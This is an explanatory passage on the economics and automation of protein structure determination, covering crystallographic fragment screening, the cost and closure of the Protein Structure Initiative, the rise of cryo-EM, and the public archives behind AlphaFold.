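Speed matters much more when researchers want hundreds of structures of the same protein. In fragment screening, they soak crystals of one protein in solutions of small molecules, usually a different one for each crystal, and look for any that bind. The molecules, called fragments, are smaller than most drugs. A few hundred fragments can sample a wide range of chemical shapes, and chemists can enlarge or join the ones that bind to make a compound that binds more strongly.

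Fragments bind weakly, so many laboratory tests miss them. X-ray crystallography can detect them and show where each one binds, so chemists can see where there is room to add atoms. According to Aishima and colleagues, fragment-based methods had put as many as 50 compounds into clinical trials by 2024, including seven that US regulators have approved as drugs. Those compounds came from fragment methods in general, so only part of the credit belongs to automated crystallography.

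*Combined crystallographic fragment screening and deep mutational scanning* describes a screen of a Zika virus protein that followed the usual procedure. At the Diamond Light Source in Britain, a machine that moves liquid with sound waves added chemical fragments to drops containing crystals. After three hours, the researchers harvested the crystals using a motorised stage and froze them. A station collected the X-ray data, and automatic pipelines processed them. The program PanDDA then searched for bound fragments. It compares many datasets from the same crystal form to establish what the protein looks like without a fragment, then finds where individual datasets differ. This method requires nearly identical crystals.

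Researchers therefore do the hard steps once. They find a construct that works, a way to purify the protein and a recipe for crystals, and they solve the first structure. That structure gives them a good starting model for the phases, and they can run every later sample with the same settings. MAX IV first collects several datasets without fragments to check that the crystals behave as expected. Its staff then run the fragment screen automatically, and users are typically not involved in data collection.

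The cost follows much the same formula as sequencing:

cost per fragment = (cost of the first good crystals and structure ÷ number of fragments) + cost of soaking, mounting and measuring one crystal

If it takes 180 days to obtain good crystals, preparation averages 18 days per fragment in a screen of ten and about four hours per fragment in a screen of 1,000. The handling time per crystal doesn't shrink as the screen grows, because a person or machine still has to handle every crystal. In this respect, fragment screening is closer to Sanger sequencing than to the newer sequencing machines.

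Crystal preparation now limits the speed of fragment screening at BioMAX, an X-ray station in Lund. The station can collect almost 500 datasets a day, but its fragment-screening facility, FragMAX, prepares and measures 200 to 300 crystals a day. Gonzalez and colleagues report 26 campaigns at FragMAX, each using 100 to 1,800 crystals. Between 1 and 10 percent of the crystals showed a bound fragment, depending on the protein and the crystal form. At FragMAX's normal rate, a campaign of 1,800 crystals would take six to nine days and produce 18 to 180 hits. Doubling the speed of the X-ray station would not shorten the campaign unless the laboratory also prepared crystals faster. Gonzalez and colleagues say the preparation equipment is cheap enough to duplicate.

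The programme at AMX's synchrotron is similar in size. It started with a pilot project in 2023 and had screened seven proteins by 2025, using about 6,600 crystals, or more than 900 per protein. Robots and software collect data from about 500 crystals a day, so the X-ray work for all seven proteins would take about two weeks. A person still has to harvest the crystals, with some mechanical help.

A hit is only a starting point, because the fragment binds weakly and may sit where it has no effect on the protein's function. A miss doesn't rule out binding, since neighbouring molecules in the crystal can block a site that would be open in a cell. Hundreds of structures of one protein may help chemists design a drug but add little to knowledge of other proteins.

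Fragment screening also does not reduce the losses at earlier steps. Users of the programme at AMX's synchrotron must supply crystals that already show detail finer than 2.5 ångströms, and many proteins of medical interest have never produced crystals that good.

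## What the Protein Structure Initiative bought, and why it was closed

From 2000 to 2015 the US government tried to do for protein structures what the Human Genome Project had done for DNA. Through the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) funded the JCSG and several other production centres. NIGMS, like NHGRI, is part of NIH. The PSI is a good test of whether the genome project's method works elsewhere, because NIGMS copied much of it and tracked the cost of the structures.

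### The plan and the money

The idea for the PSI came from scientists who had seen genome sequencing succeed, according to NIGMS (2007). They pointed out that the Protein Data Bank was growing fast but the number of new kinds of structure was not keeping up. Nobody could solve the structure of every protein, so they proposed that centres solve one from each family of similar proteins and that computational biologists use it as a template to model the rest, a technique called homology modelling. The PSI's mission was to make most protein structures "easily available from knowledge of their corresponding DNA sequences".

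The original goal was 10,000 structures in ten years, out of an estimated 40,000 protein families, according to *Structural Genomics, Round 2* (Service, 2005). PSI leaders later admitted that this figure was little more than an optimistic guess. By March 2008 the centres had solved 2,943 structures.

NIGMS managed the centres much as NHGRI had managed its own. It used cooperative agreements and required centres to list their targets in a shared database and release their structures quickly. It started with nine pilot centres and in 2005 moved to four large ones, with six smaller centres for difficult problems such as proteins in cell membranes. The directors of the four large centres were in touch every week to divide up the targets.

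Norvell, the PSI's director, described it in *The Protein Structure Initiative, Five Years Later* as a ten-year, $600 million effort. A review panel later put the total for those ten years at $765 million, including improvements to X-ray stations. A third phase began in 2010. *Nature* reported in 2013 that the programme had averaged about $70 million a year, which would put its whole cost at roughly $1 billion. Japan, Canada and several European countries had similar projects. Worldwide, structural genomics cost about $2 billion in 2010 dollars and had produced more than 13,500 structures by 2015. That is about $148,000 per structure, though the money also paid for equipment and new methods.

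### What a structure cost

In *The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006), Chandonia and Brenner compared the production centres with ordinary laboratories, using structures reported up to January 2005. Both worked at the Berkeley Structural Genomics Center, one of the nine pilot centres, so they were assessing their own programme.

In the last year studied, the PSI centres spent an average of $138,000 per structure, calculated by dividing their budgets by the number of structures. The most productive, the Midwest Center for Structural Genomics, spent $67,000. The comparison with ordinary laboratories relied on an estimate of $250,000 to $300,000 per structure from a 2003 meeting of NIGMS's advisory council. Nobody had published the method behind that estimate.

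The centres also solved smaller structures. Entries from ordinary laboratories contained an average of 1.4 different protein chains, while few entries from the centres had more than one. In the last year of the pilot phase, the centres' costs were 46 to 59 percent of those of ordinary laboratories per structure, and 66 to 85 percent per amino acid. Over the whole pilot phase, when the centres were still building their pipelines, they spent 2 to 32 percent more per amino acid than ordinary laboratories.

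Chandonia and Brenner asked readers to treat all these figures with great caution. Outside collaborators had paid for part of the work on some of the centres' structures, and the centres had solved others before their funding began. Both facts made the centres look more productive than they were. But the centres had also spent heavily on equipment and new methods that might not yet have increased their output.

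The advantage was much larger for new kinds of protein:

| Output | Average cost at PSI centres, whole pilot phase | Estimated cost in ordinary laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Any structure | $211,000 | $250,000 to $300,000 |
| Structure less than 30 percent identical in sequence to earlier ones | $364,000 | $532,000 to $1.9 million |
| First structure in a protein family | $1.0 million | $1.5 million to $5.5 million |
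| New fold, or new group of distantly related families | $2.2 million | $2.0 million to $7.3 million |

This comparison puts ordinary laboratories at a disadvantage, because most of them were not looking for new families. They were usually studying a familiar protein, for example with a mutation or with another molecule bound to it, and the table compares the cost of all that work with the few new families they happened to find.

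Structural genomics centres worldwide produced about a fifth of new structures but about half of those that were the first in their protein family. Yet the total number of families gaining a first structure had stayed at around 20 a month since 1999, as the centres' contribution rose and that of other laboratories fell. Some laboratories may have left new families to the centres, in which case the PSI replaced some discoveries those laboratories would have made, as well as adding new ones. The easier families may also have been running out, and the total might have fallen without the centres.

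The centres looked less efficient beside the best individual laboratories. Thomas Steitz's group at Yale, which solved the structure of the larger part of the ribosome, the machine that makes proteins in cells, ran on about $1.5 million a year, compared with $5.7 million for the average PSI centre. It spent about $166,000 per structure, but its structures contained 12 different protein chains on average, so each chain cost about $14,000, less than a quarter of the Midwest centre's cost in its best year. Chandonia and Brenner warned that their measures may favour large complexes. They also removed duplicate chains only within a structure, so several structures of the same ribosome would count its proteins several times. Steitz's laboratory was also one of the best in the world, so its costs are weak evidence of what an average laboratory would have achieved with the same money.

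### Nine steps instead of one machine

The cost per structure continued to fall. NIGMS put it at $94,000 for the year to June 2006, and by 2008 supporters of the PSI were quoting about $66,000, according to Science (2008). The lower figure depends on which spending one counts. Each year the four large centres together cost about $40 million and averaged 135 structures each, or about $74,000 per structure. Dividing the whole programme's $65 million by the same number of structures gives about $120,000. Part of the fall came from choosing the best centres, since the Midwest centre had already reached $67,000 by early 2005.

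Supporters put the cost of a structure at $250,000 in 2000. The fall from that figure to $66,000 is nearly fourfold, with the cost halving about every four years. The fall from the PSI's first year, when each structure cost $670,000, is about tenfold, but that year's cost included buying and installing the robots.

Sequencing did far better. The cost of a genome fell 13-fold in the last six years of capillary machines and more than 900-fold in the next four. The first period is the fairer comparison with the PSI, because in both cases a few large centres were improving a production line without changing the basic method. In that period, the gap between the two was only about threefold. Most of the difference between the two fields came from the new sequencing machines, which had no equivalent in structural genomics.

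The number of technologies involved helps to explain why. Service counted nine steps in producing a protein structure, from cloning the gene to calculating the structure from X-ray data, while sequencing relied chiefly on one technology. If the nine steps cost the same and one became a thousand times cheaper, the total cost would fall by only 11 percent. If eight did, the total would fall about ninefold, because the last step would still cost the same. A thousandfold saving would require all nine to become a thousand times cheaper. Even a fourfold saving would require engineers to make seven of the steps almost free, or every step four times cheaper.

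Sequencing also had several steps, but DNA is so uniform that massively parallel machines could eliminate some of the slowest ones at once. The crystallography centres had to automate each step separately, and the proteins they worked with behaved differently from one another.

Automation made each attempt cheaper without making success much more likely. Raymond Stevens, a structural biologist at the Scripps Research Institute, complained in 2005 that only 2 to 10 percent of targets became structures, a share that had hardly changed as output rose. He wanted NIGMS to spend more on technology before paying for mass production. Thomas Terwilliger, who led one of the pilot centres, thought the losses mattered less, because if one protein failed, a centre could usually find another in the same family that worked. Such substitution works for a survey of families, but it is much less help to a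 biologist who needs the structure of one particular human protein.

### The dispute over what the structures were worth

Chandonia and Brenner also counted citations, a rough sign of how much other scientists use a result. They compared 104 structures that structural genomics centres deposited between September 2001 and August 2002 with 104 chosen at random from those that other laboratories deposited in the same period. By November 2005 the centres' structures had a mean of 11 citations and a median of 4, while the others had a mean of 21 and a median of 11.5.

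Part of the gap arose because 34 of the centres' structures had not yet been described in a paper, compared with six of the others. Leaving those out raises the means to about 16 for the centres and 22 for the others. The centres could produce structures faster than they could explain them, and the PSI's pilot phase did not pay for detailed studies of what the proteins did.

Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, thought the whole aim was mistaken. In *An idea whose time has gone* (2007), he argued that a structure is valuable when it helps answer a question about a particular protein, and that with tens of thousands already available, one more was worth little by itself. He also doubted that models of related proteins would be accurate enough for designing drugs. Even a structure determined by experiment can mislead drug designers. When Novartis was developing the leukaemia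 drug Gleevec, the only available structure of its target showed the protein in its open form, but the drug binds to the closed form.

NIGMS asked a panel of nine scientists, chaired by the structural biologist Janet Smith, to assess the programme that year. In NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*, the panel praised the pipelines and especially the technology. At one synchrotron in California, for example, about 75 percent of users were now collecting data remotely from their own laboratories. By the panel's measure, 71 percent of the protein chains the PSI had solved were novel, compared with 16 percent outside the four large centres. But the panel judged those centres "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research".

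One of the panel's objections was that the survey had no end. The human genome has a fixed length, but cheaper sequencing kept turning up new protein families, which moved the survey's goal further away. The panel cited an analysis that had sorted more than ten million protein sequences into about 300,000 clusters. Only around 10,000 clusters had a known structure, and about 15 percent of those structures had come from the PSI. By this count, seven years of work had covered about half a percent of the clusters.

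Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, replied that most of the new families contained only one or a few proteins, and that most new sequences belonged to families biologists already knew. Gaetano Montelione, who led the PSI centre in the north-eastern United States, similarly argued that one structure from a very large family could guide research on many proteins. These arguments are compatible with the panel's figures, because a survey can miss most families and still cover a large share of proteins. The PSI's progress therefore looked much better when measured by proteins than by families.

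They disagreed more directly about modelling. The panel said that the new structures had not led to significantly more accurate models. John Moult, who ran a regular protein structure prediction competition, objected that this had never been the aim. The PSI was supposed to let modellers apply existing methods to more proteins, and by one estimate its structures had made more than 40,000 additional models possible. In Moult's competition, the share of models close enough to the real structure to add useful information also rose, from 60 percent in 2002 to 80 percent in 2006, though he did not give the PSI all the credit.

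How accurate a model needs to be depends on its use. Berg pointed out that a rough one can show where a mutation falls in a protein. Designing a drug usually requires much finer detail, and the panel found that the PSI's structures had done little to help with it. David Baker's group at the University of Washington searched all known structures for shapes that might fit a chosen target, then redesigned the best matches to bind it more tightly. This worked better with more structures to search, and Baker did not think anyone had foreseen this use when the PSI began.

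Both sides were also guessing about the structures' future value. Ian Wilson, the head of the JCSG, expected very large benefits within two or three years. Smith compared the PSI with the Human Genome Project, whose data biologists had started using immediately: "There was no need to ask, 'Was this worthwhile?'" Her comparison is a fair criticism of the PSI as a copy of the genome project, but it doesn't show what the structures would eventually be worth, because people can take much longer to find uses for some data than for others.

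The PSI's technology was easier to defend, though Petsko dismissed it too. He said it had done nothing for his own work, where the biochemistry was usually the hard part. European structural biologists replied that automated X-ray stations now let researchers use crystals that would have been too small a few years earlier. But Banci, Baumeister and colleagues (2007), in *An idea whose time has come*, conceded that no structural genomics project had yet led to a drug in clinical use. They preferred the European approach of choosing proteins for their importance to health. The panel did agree with Petsko that the main bottleneck in structural biology was still producing soluble protein.

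A dispute about money lay behind the scientific argument. Petsko calculated that the PSI's $60 million a year could pay for 100 to 200 individual research grants. The panel estimated that the PSI's centres took between a fifth and a quarter of the main US funding for determining structures. Berg thought the panel had overstated the PSI's budget. The panel's method gives a share of about 14 to 18 percent if only the $40 million for the four large centres is counted.

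Closing the PSI would not necessarily have paid for Petsko's grants either. Berg said the money would return to NIGMS's general budget, where the share for individual grants in structural biology would rise only from 6.3 percent to perhaps 6.7 percent. The scientists who had worked for the PSI would also be competing for those grants.

### A third phase, then closure

NIGMS kept the production centres after 2010 but changed what they worked on. In the new phase, called PSI:Biology, most targets were to come from partnerships with biologists and nominations from other scientists. This answered the critics' main complaint, but important proteins are often difficult ones. According to final figures from the PSI:Biology Network (2017), the phase produced 1,833 structures, including only 116 of membrane proteins and 43 of complexes of two or more proteins. If the phase cost $70 million a year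 for five years, each structure cost about $190,000, nearly three times the supporters' figure for 2008. That overstates the cost of the structures themselves, because the money also paid for biological studies and for centres working on membrane proteins.

The same figures partly support the critics, because work on a few proteins of wide interest was cited about as often as work on more than a thousand others. One PSI:Biology centre specialised in GPCRs, a family of receptors in cell membranes on which many drugs act. It solved the structures of only 16 of its target proteins, and its 57 papers had 7,423 citations by 2017. The four large centres solved more than 1,300 targets, and their 406 papers had 7,447 citations. However, papers on popular subjects tend to be cited more, and GPCRs were already very popular.

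In September 2013 NIGMS announced that it would wind the PSI down. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* gives the reasons. Automatic government spending cuts had reduced NIH's budget by 5 percent that year, and NIH was rejecting more than 80 percent of competitive grant applications. Jon Lorsch, who had become director of NIGMS in August, wanted to give priority to research that scientists proposed themselves over programmes that NIH designed. An advisory council had concluded that the PSI was successful but had run its course.

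The closure is therefore weak evidence that the PSI had failed. Less than two months later, NIGMS also ended the protected budget of its research network on how genes affect the response to drugs, which suggests that a shortage of money and a change of policy contributed to the closure, along with the PSI's own record. Steven Almo, who led one of the large centres, was disappointed to lose the funding just as the new phase was becoming productive, while Petsko was thrilled.

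The structures stayed in the public archive, and AI researchers later used them. Ordinary research has not taken over the initiative's survey of protein families. Chandonia and Brenner report in *Structural Genomics' Role in Innovative Structure Characterization* that laboratories now solve more than 1,000 structures a month, compared with about 300 in the early 2000s, but fewer than 2 percent are the first from a protein family. That is roughly 20 new families a month, about the same as in 2005. The lack of growth is partly to be expected, since fewer large families still lack a structure.

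## How cryo-electron microscopy became fast and largely automatic

When NIGMS announced the end of the Protein Structure Initiative in 2013, cryo-EM was still a minor source of protein structures. The Protein Data Bank released 119 new structures from electron microscopy that year and 8,705 from X-ray crystallography, according to *PDB Statistics* from RCSB PDB, the archive's US partner. In 2025 it released 7,240 from electron microscopy. Cryo-EM appealed to researchers largely because it doesn't need crystals.

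### From frozen molecules to a structure

The usual method is single-particle cryo-EM, in which a particle is one copy of the molecule. Researchers make and purify the protein much as crystallographers do. They put a drop on a grid, a metal disc a few millimetres across covered by a thin film full of tiny holes. Filter paper soaks up nearly all the liquid, leaving a layer of water across the holes that is ideally only a little thicker than the molecules. A machine then plunges the grid into liquid ethane. The water freezes too fast to form crystals, so the molecules are fixed in glassy ice, ideally facing in all directions.

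The microscope's electrons damage the molecules as they pass through the ice. For every electron that contributes usefully to the image, three or four others deposit energy in the sample and break chemical bonds, according to Bai, Fernandez and colleagues (2013), in *Ribosome structures to near-atomic resolution from thirty thousand cryo-EM particles*. Researchers therefore use so few electrons that each molecule appears only as a faint smudge, and they recover the detail by averaging images of many copies. The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of images, so averaging 10,000 copies gives an image 100 times clearer than a single one.

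Software first has to find the particles in each image, a step known as picking. It then sorts them into groups that look alike, so that researchers can discard broken molecules and specks of ice. Each remaining image is a projection, a flat view through the whole molecule, like a medical X-ray. A hospital scanner combines such views from known angles into a three-dimensional picture, but cryo-EM software has to work the angles out. It starts with a rough shape, calculates how that shape would look from many directions, and finds which views best match each particle. It then builds a better shape from the particles and repeats the process.

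This procedure can go wrong, because random noise lined up against a guess begins to look like the guess. The standard safeguard is to split the particles in half and reconstruct each half separately. The resolution is roughly the finest detail on which the two maps agree. If the map is good enough, researchers fit the chain of amino acids into it, as crystallographers do.

Yifan Cheng, whose laboratory produced some of the early high-resolution structures, compares the number of particle images to the size of a crystal, and the accuracy of their alignment to how well the crystal's molecules are packed. In cryo-EM, software aligns images of the molecules, so the molecules don't have to be physically lined up in a crystal. Cryo-EM also doesn't have crystallography's phase problem, because an image records where the parts of a molecule are as well as how strongly they scatter.

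Cryo-electron microscopy most helped the study of molecules that rarely form good crystals, such as large assemblies, membrane proteins, and proteins that change shape. Flexibility usually ruins a crystal, but software can sometimes sort microscope images of the different shapes into separate groups. Bai and colleagues divided images of yeast ribosomes into sets of 35,813 and 22,638 particles. The main difference was that one part of the ribosome had turned by about two degrees.

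### Cameras that count electrons

For decades cryo-EM maps were too blurred for this. In *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, the microscopist Helen Saibil recalls that many crystallographers dismissed the field as "blobology". *New tools for automated high-resolution cryo-EM structure determination in RELION-3* reports that before 2010, cryo-EM had resolved detail finer than 4 ångströms only for large, highly symmetrical viruses. Each of these viruses contains many identical copies of the same protein, so even a single image of one provides many copies to average.

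The camera was part of the trouble. Photographic film recorded fine detail fairly well, but someone had to develop and scan every sheet. Digital cameras made automatic collection possible, but they converted the electrons into light first, which spread the signal and lost detail. The first prototypes of direct electron detectors, which register electrons in a thin layer of silicon, became available in 2012. These detectors were also fast enough to record a short movie instead of a single picture.

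Gatan's K2 camera was a further advance. Li, Mooney and colleagues (2013) explain in *Electron counting and beam-induced motion correction enable near atomic resolution* that electrons leave varying amounts of energy in a detector, which creates noise if the camera adds up the energy. The K2 instead read its sensor 400 times a second and counted each electron it detected as one.

If two electrons hit the same spot between readings, a counting camera records only one, so the beam has to be weak and the exposure long. Li and colleagues used exposures of about five seconds and expected the sample to drift in that time. They planned to correct for this by dividing each exposure into 24 frames and realigning them. When they did, they found that the electron beam caused most of the movement by disturbing the ice. The sample moved more than 10 ångströms in most of their 553 images, and about 4 ångströms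 or less in only four.

Their test protein was the proteasome, a barrel-shaped assembly that breaks down other proteins:

| Images of the proteasome | Finest detail, in ångströms |
|---|---|
| Best earlier result, on film | 5.6 |
| Counting camera, movement not corrected | 4.2 |
| Same images, each frame shifted as a whole | 3.5 |
| Same images, local movement corrected and worst frames left out | 3.3 |

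The existing crystal structure had a resolution of 3.4 ångströms, so the new map was about as good. The first row comes from a different set of images, so the camera may not explain all of the improvement from 5.6 to 4.2 ångströms. The other rows use the same exposures, and their improvement came from processing. That processing would have been impossible with film, which records only the blurred total, and much harder with a noisy camera, because each short frame contains little signal.

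Bai and colleagues ran a similar test with a different direct detector and bacterial ribosomes. When they ignored the movement and averaged all 16 frames of each exposure, they got a resolution of 6.5 ångströms. Splitting each exposure into shorter pieces and aligning the pieces independently improved it to 5.4. Very short pieces gave a worse result because the software could no longer determine the molecule's orientation. They got their best resolution, 5.1 ångströms, by setting the software to treat orientations far from a particle's average as unlikely, on the assumption that a particle moves only slightly during an exposure.

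RELION, a program written by Sjors Scheres, one of the paper's authors, applies the same kind of reasoning to the whole reconstruction. It weights many possible directions for a noisy particle by their probability instead of choosing a single best one. This reduces manual tuning and the risk of treating noise as detail. The later program cryoSPARC made reconstruction much faster by using graphics processors and working out the rough initial shape from small random batches of particles.

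### Why more images could not replace better ones

Before these cameras, researchers could try to make up for poor images by collecting more of them. A standard rule shows why this worked so badly. The number of particles N needed to reach detail of size d grows as

N ∝ exp(B/2d²)

B measures how quickly the signal fades at finer detail because of movement, the camera and errors in alignment. Bai and colleagues used 35,813 yeast ribosomes to get a map at 4.5 ångströms. They estimated that a million particles of the same quality would give about 3.3 ångströms if nothing else limited the resolution. Needing 28 times as many particles for that improvement corresponds to a B of roughly 160 square ångströms. If better hardware and software halved B, the same improvement would take five or six times as many particles.

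The best ribosome map in the public archive at the time had a resolution of 5.5 ångströms and was made from almost 1.4 million particles. Bai and colleagues made a better map from about a fortieth as many particles, in a single session at the microscope.

Ribosomes were a favourable case because they are large and contain a lot of RNA, which stands out well in the ice. *Structure of the TRPV1 ion channel determined by electron cryo-microscopy* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, December 2013) provided a more convincing one. TRPV1 is the membrane protein that responds to capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn. Drug companies were interested in it as a target for painkillers, but nobody had obtained a crystal structure of any complete channel in its family. Liao and colleagues first reached a resolution of 8.8 ångströms with an older kind of camera, then 3.4 with the K2 and motion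 correction, which was enough to build a model of most of the protein from the map.

They had also moved from a 200-kilovolt microscope to a 300-kilovolt one and collected three times as many images, so the comparison doesn't isolate the camera's effect. They still depended on crystallography for one part of the channel, inserting an existing crystal structure of that fragment where the map was less clear.

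Smaller proteins remained harder because they give less signal to align. *Beam-induced motion correction for sub-megadalton cryo-EM particles* (Scheres, 2014) describes an improved correction that assumes neighbouring particles move together, which lets the software combine their signals. The method worked even on particles lighter than 200 kilodaltons, or about 1,800 amino acids. Cryo-EM had previously worked best on particles at least five times as heavy.

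### Moving the beam instead of the stage

A grid has thousands of holes, and to collect a dataset, an operator once had to move the sample stage to each one, wait for it to stop vibrating, focus, and take a picture. Software now does this unattended, after photographing the grid at low magnification to find the usable holes. Programs trained on earlier sessions can also rank the holes by how promising the ice looks.

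Even with automation, the microscope was slow because the stage had to settle after each move. The larger gain came from keeping the stage still and bending the beam to reach a group of nearby holes. Bending the beam distorts the image, so the idea took years to catch on, but software can now measure and correct the distortion. *High-resolution cryo-EM using beam-image shift at 200 keV* compared the two methods on the same microscope and reported 73 exposures an hour when moving the beam and 30 when moving the stage. Newer cameras then raised the rate much further.

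By 2026 the camera was causing most of the delay. In *Ultra-rapid cryo-EM data acquisition method enabled by continuous recording*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a two-second exposure occupied Gatan's newer K3 camera for about 4.1 seconds, including a fixed delay of about 1.7 seconds every time it started and stopped. They left the camera running and had the microscope blank the beam while moving to the next hole, so that software could later cut the recording at the dark frames. This reduced the time for a group of 100 holes from 547 seconds to 254, with no new hardware and no loss of quality in the finished maps.

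The last column below gives the time each method would need for 6,406 images, the number used to determine a 2.85-ångström structure in *Cryo-EM structure of the human MON1A−CCZ1−RAB7A complex*.

| Method | Images per hour | Time for 6,406 images |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the stage, 200-kilovolt microscope, 2020 | 30 | 9 days |
| Moving the beam, same microscope, 2020 | 73 | 3.7 days |
| Moving the beam, 300-kilovolt microscope, 2021 | more than 250 | about a day |
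| Moving the beam, typical good rate with recent cameras | about 420 | 15 hours |
| Continuous recording, 2026 | about 1,420 | 4.5 hours |

The 2021 figure comes from *Coma-corrected rapid single-particle cryo-EM data collection on the CRYO ARM 300* (Efremov and Stroobants, 2021), and the last two come from Yang and colleagues. The first row is unusually slow. Yang and colleagues put the limit for moving the stage at just under 3,000 images a day, and at that rate this structure would take about two days. Continuous recording is about 11 times faster than that limit.

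This approach can't speed up collection much further, because exposure accounts for 200 of the 254 seconds that 100 holes now take. Removing every remaining delay would make collection only about a quarter faster. The new method helps more at higher magnification, where exposures are shorter and delays take up a larger share of the time. With half-second exposures, it was 3.8 times as fast as the old one.

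Laboratories also process images while the microscope is still collecting them. If the ice is bad or the particles have fallen apart, the operator can find out during the session and change the grid.

### Picking particles and building models

Most of the candidate particles that software picks from the images are unusable and have to be sorted out, which would be impractical by hand. For the human complex in the table, the software picked 4.55 million candidates, and the final map used 492,272 of them, or about 11 percent.

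In 2013 Liao and colleagues picked about 2,000 particles of TRPV1 interactively to make templates, used a program to find similar ones, and then checked the results and removed bad picks. In *Comparative immunogenic and structural analysis of virus-like particle and inactivated whole-virion vaccines*, 37 particles picked by hand were enough for the software to find 61,454 more. Virus-like particles are large and easy to see, but for harder cases laboratories train a neural network. In *Diversity of electron-bifurcating CO2-fixing supercomplexes in methanogens*, a simple program first picked 163,206 candidates, and sorting reduced these to 52,683. A program called Topaz, trained on those, then found 525,622 candidates in the same images.

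Model building is less automatic than particle picking. Liao and colleagues traced TRPV1's chain through the map and identified its amino acids mainly by recognizing the bulkiest ones. Researchers now usually begin with a structure predicted by AlphaFold. *Structure of the complex of C1q-like 3 protein with adhesion-GPCR BAI3* describes placing the predicted models in a 2.8-ångström map, rebuilding them by hand, and doing the final refinement with software.

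AI agents have started to take over the decisions between these steps. *Cryo-EM processing and modeling that runs on its own* presents CryoPilot, a system that uses a commercial language model to run cryoSPARC, inspect the results, choose the next job and build a model. The paper offers example maps from public datasets, which don't establish how often the system would succeed with a new protein. *Fold’EM* (2026) aims to infer atomic positions directly from the particle images, without a map and using fewer images. If this works widely, it will reduce the microscope time each structure needs, but researchers will still have to freeze a good sample.

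### Structures per year

Cryo-EM has grown enormously since 2013, while crystallography has stayed at about the same level:

| Year of release | Cryo-EM structures | X-ray structures |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 119 | 8,705 |
| 2016 | 412 | 9,921 |
| 2020 | 2,386 | 11,194 |
| 2023 | 4,576 | 9,582 |
| 2025 | 7,240 | 10,083 |
| 2026, incomplete | 2,210 by early May | 2,767 by early April |

The annual number of cryo-EM structures doubled about every 19 months from 2013 to 2020, and since then it has taken about three years to double. Growth was bound to slow as the number of users stopped multiplying, but the absolute increase is still large. EMDataResource's *Statistics* (2026) listed 36,302 structures from electron microscopy on 12 August, 513 more than three weeks earlier, a rate of almost 9,000 a year.

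Cryo-EM has probably overtaken crystallography in new work. In the first quarter of 2026, researchers deposited 5,306 structures, 54.5 percent from electron microscopy and 44.5 percent from X-rays, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026). For all of 2025, RCSB PDB put the shares at 45.3 and 53.1 percent. Releases lag behind deposits because about 85 percent of depositors ask the archive to hold a structure until they publish. The first-quarter result could be a fluctuation, but it continues a long trend.

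Since the X-ray figures stayed flat, cryo-EM seems to have mostly added to crystallography's output instead of replacing it, although some laboratories switched. The two methods also suit different jobs, and crystallography is still better for fragment screening, for example. An entry in the archive isn't necessarily a new protein, since many cryo-EM papers report the same molecule in several shapes or bound to different drugs.

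### Expensive microscopes and shared centres

A top 300-kilovolt microscope costs several million dollars, and it needs a room with very little vibration, a service contract and skilled staff. Few laboratories can keep one busy. Cryo-EM has therefore developed rather like synchrotron crystallography, with shared centres that take samples from many groups. Since 2018 NIH has paid for national centres where outside researchers can collect data for free. *Built for Discovery* (2026), from Brookhaven National Laboratory, marks five years of another shared facility at Brookhaven, which also houses the AMX X-ray station.

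Faster collection matters more when the machine is this expensive. Suppose a day on the microscope costs $10,000. The 6,406 images for the human complex would then cost about $21,000 at 3,000 images a day, $6,400 at 10,000 a day, and $1,900 with continuous recording. The saving is substantial, but closer to what the genome centres achieved with capillary machines than to the later savings in sequencing. It also applies only to microscope time, not to making the protein or to salaries.

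The other way to cut the cost is to use a simpler microscope that runs at 100 kilovolts. Electrons at this voltage are slower and scatter more strongly, so in very thin ice they can give more signal for the same damage to the sample. The microscope can also be smaller and much cheaper. However, for a long time nobody sold a good direct detector for this voltage, and thick ice degrades the images more than it does at higher voltages. Even so, laboratories can use such a microscope to check their samples, which is a large part of the work, before booking time on a better one.

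### What still goes wrong in the ice

Freezing a grid takes seconds, but getting a good one can take months. Ice that is too thick adds noise and lets molecules overlap, while ice that is too thin may squeeze them out of the middle of the hole. Instruct-ERIC's *EMBL Course*, a description of a training school in Heidelberg, says that nobody can predict the ideal settings, so students should prepare several grids in different ways and screen them. A modern microscope can hold up to 12 grids at a time. Even good grids have bad areas. The project that trained Topaz kept 5,882 of its 9,633 exposures, after rejecting those with ice crystals or too little detail.

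The surface of the water does more harm than its thickness, because many proteins stick to the boundary between water and air, and some unfold there. Proteins can hardly avoid the surface in such a thin layer. A medium-sized protein drifts 50 billionths of a metre, a typical thickness for the ice, in about 20 millionths of a second, and Liao and colleagues blotted their grids for six seconds. Newer freezing machines print or spray tiny drops onto the grid and freeze it within a fraction of a second, which can reduce sticking. But speed alone can't prevent it, because even in a tenth of a second a protein has time to reach the surface thousands of times. Researchers also add detergents to occupy the surface, or attach the proteins to a very thin sheet of carbon, but each remedy works only for some proteins and spoils others.

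Proteins that survive at the surface often all stick to it by the same side, a problem called preferred orientation. The images then show them from only one direction, which smears the map. Taking more images of the same view doesn't help. Tilting the grid does, but at 40 degrees the electrons have to pass through 30 percent more ice. In October, CryoSPARC (2026) still described preferred orientation as a persistent challenge, especially for the small proteins that interest drug companies. The company reports that its automated workflows improved the maps from nine difficult datasets. Software can make better use of rare views, but it can't measure views that are missing from the images.

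Before any of this, researchers have to make the protein. Cryo-EM needs very little of it. Liao and colleagues put two microlitres of solution on each grid, containing about 0.6 micrograms of the TRPV1 channel. But the protein has to be pure and intact. To achieve that, they had to find a shortened version of the channel that was more stable than the natural one, produce it in human cells, and replace the detergent around it with another substance that kept it from clumping.

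The 2004 figures from the crystallography pipelines give a rough idea of how much this limits output. Out of 1,000 targets, researchers purified 91 and solved the structures of at most 33, so even if cryo-EM had worked on all 91, it would have raised the number of structures less than threefold. Many of those targets were small bacterial proteins, which suit crystallography better. The gain was much larger than average for a membrane protein like TRPV1, which researchers could purify but not crystallize.

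## How shared archives of measurements made AI prediction possible

AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. It needs no new experiment, but it depends on a very large number of earlier ones, in which sequencing machines supplied the sequences and crystallography and other experimental methods supplied the structures. By 2020, laboratories had been putting both into public archives for decades, mostly with no thought of AI.

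### Compulsory deposit and a common format

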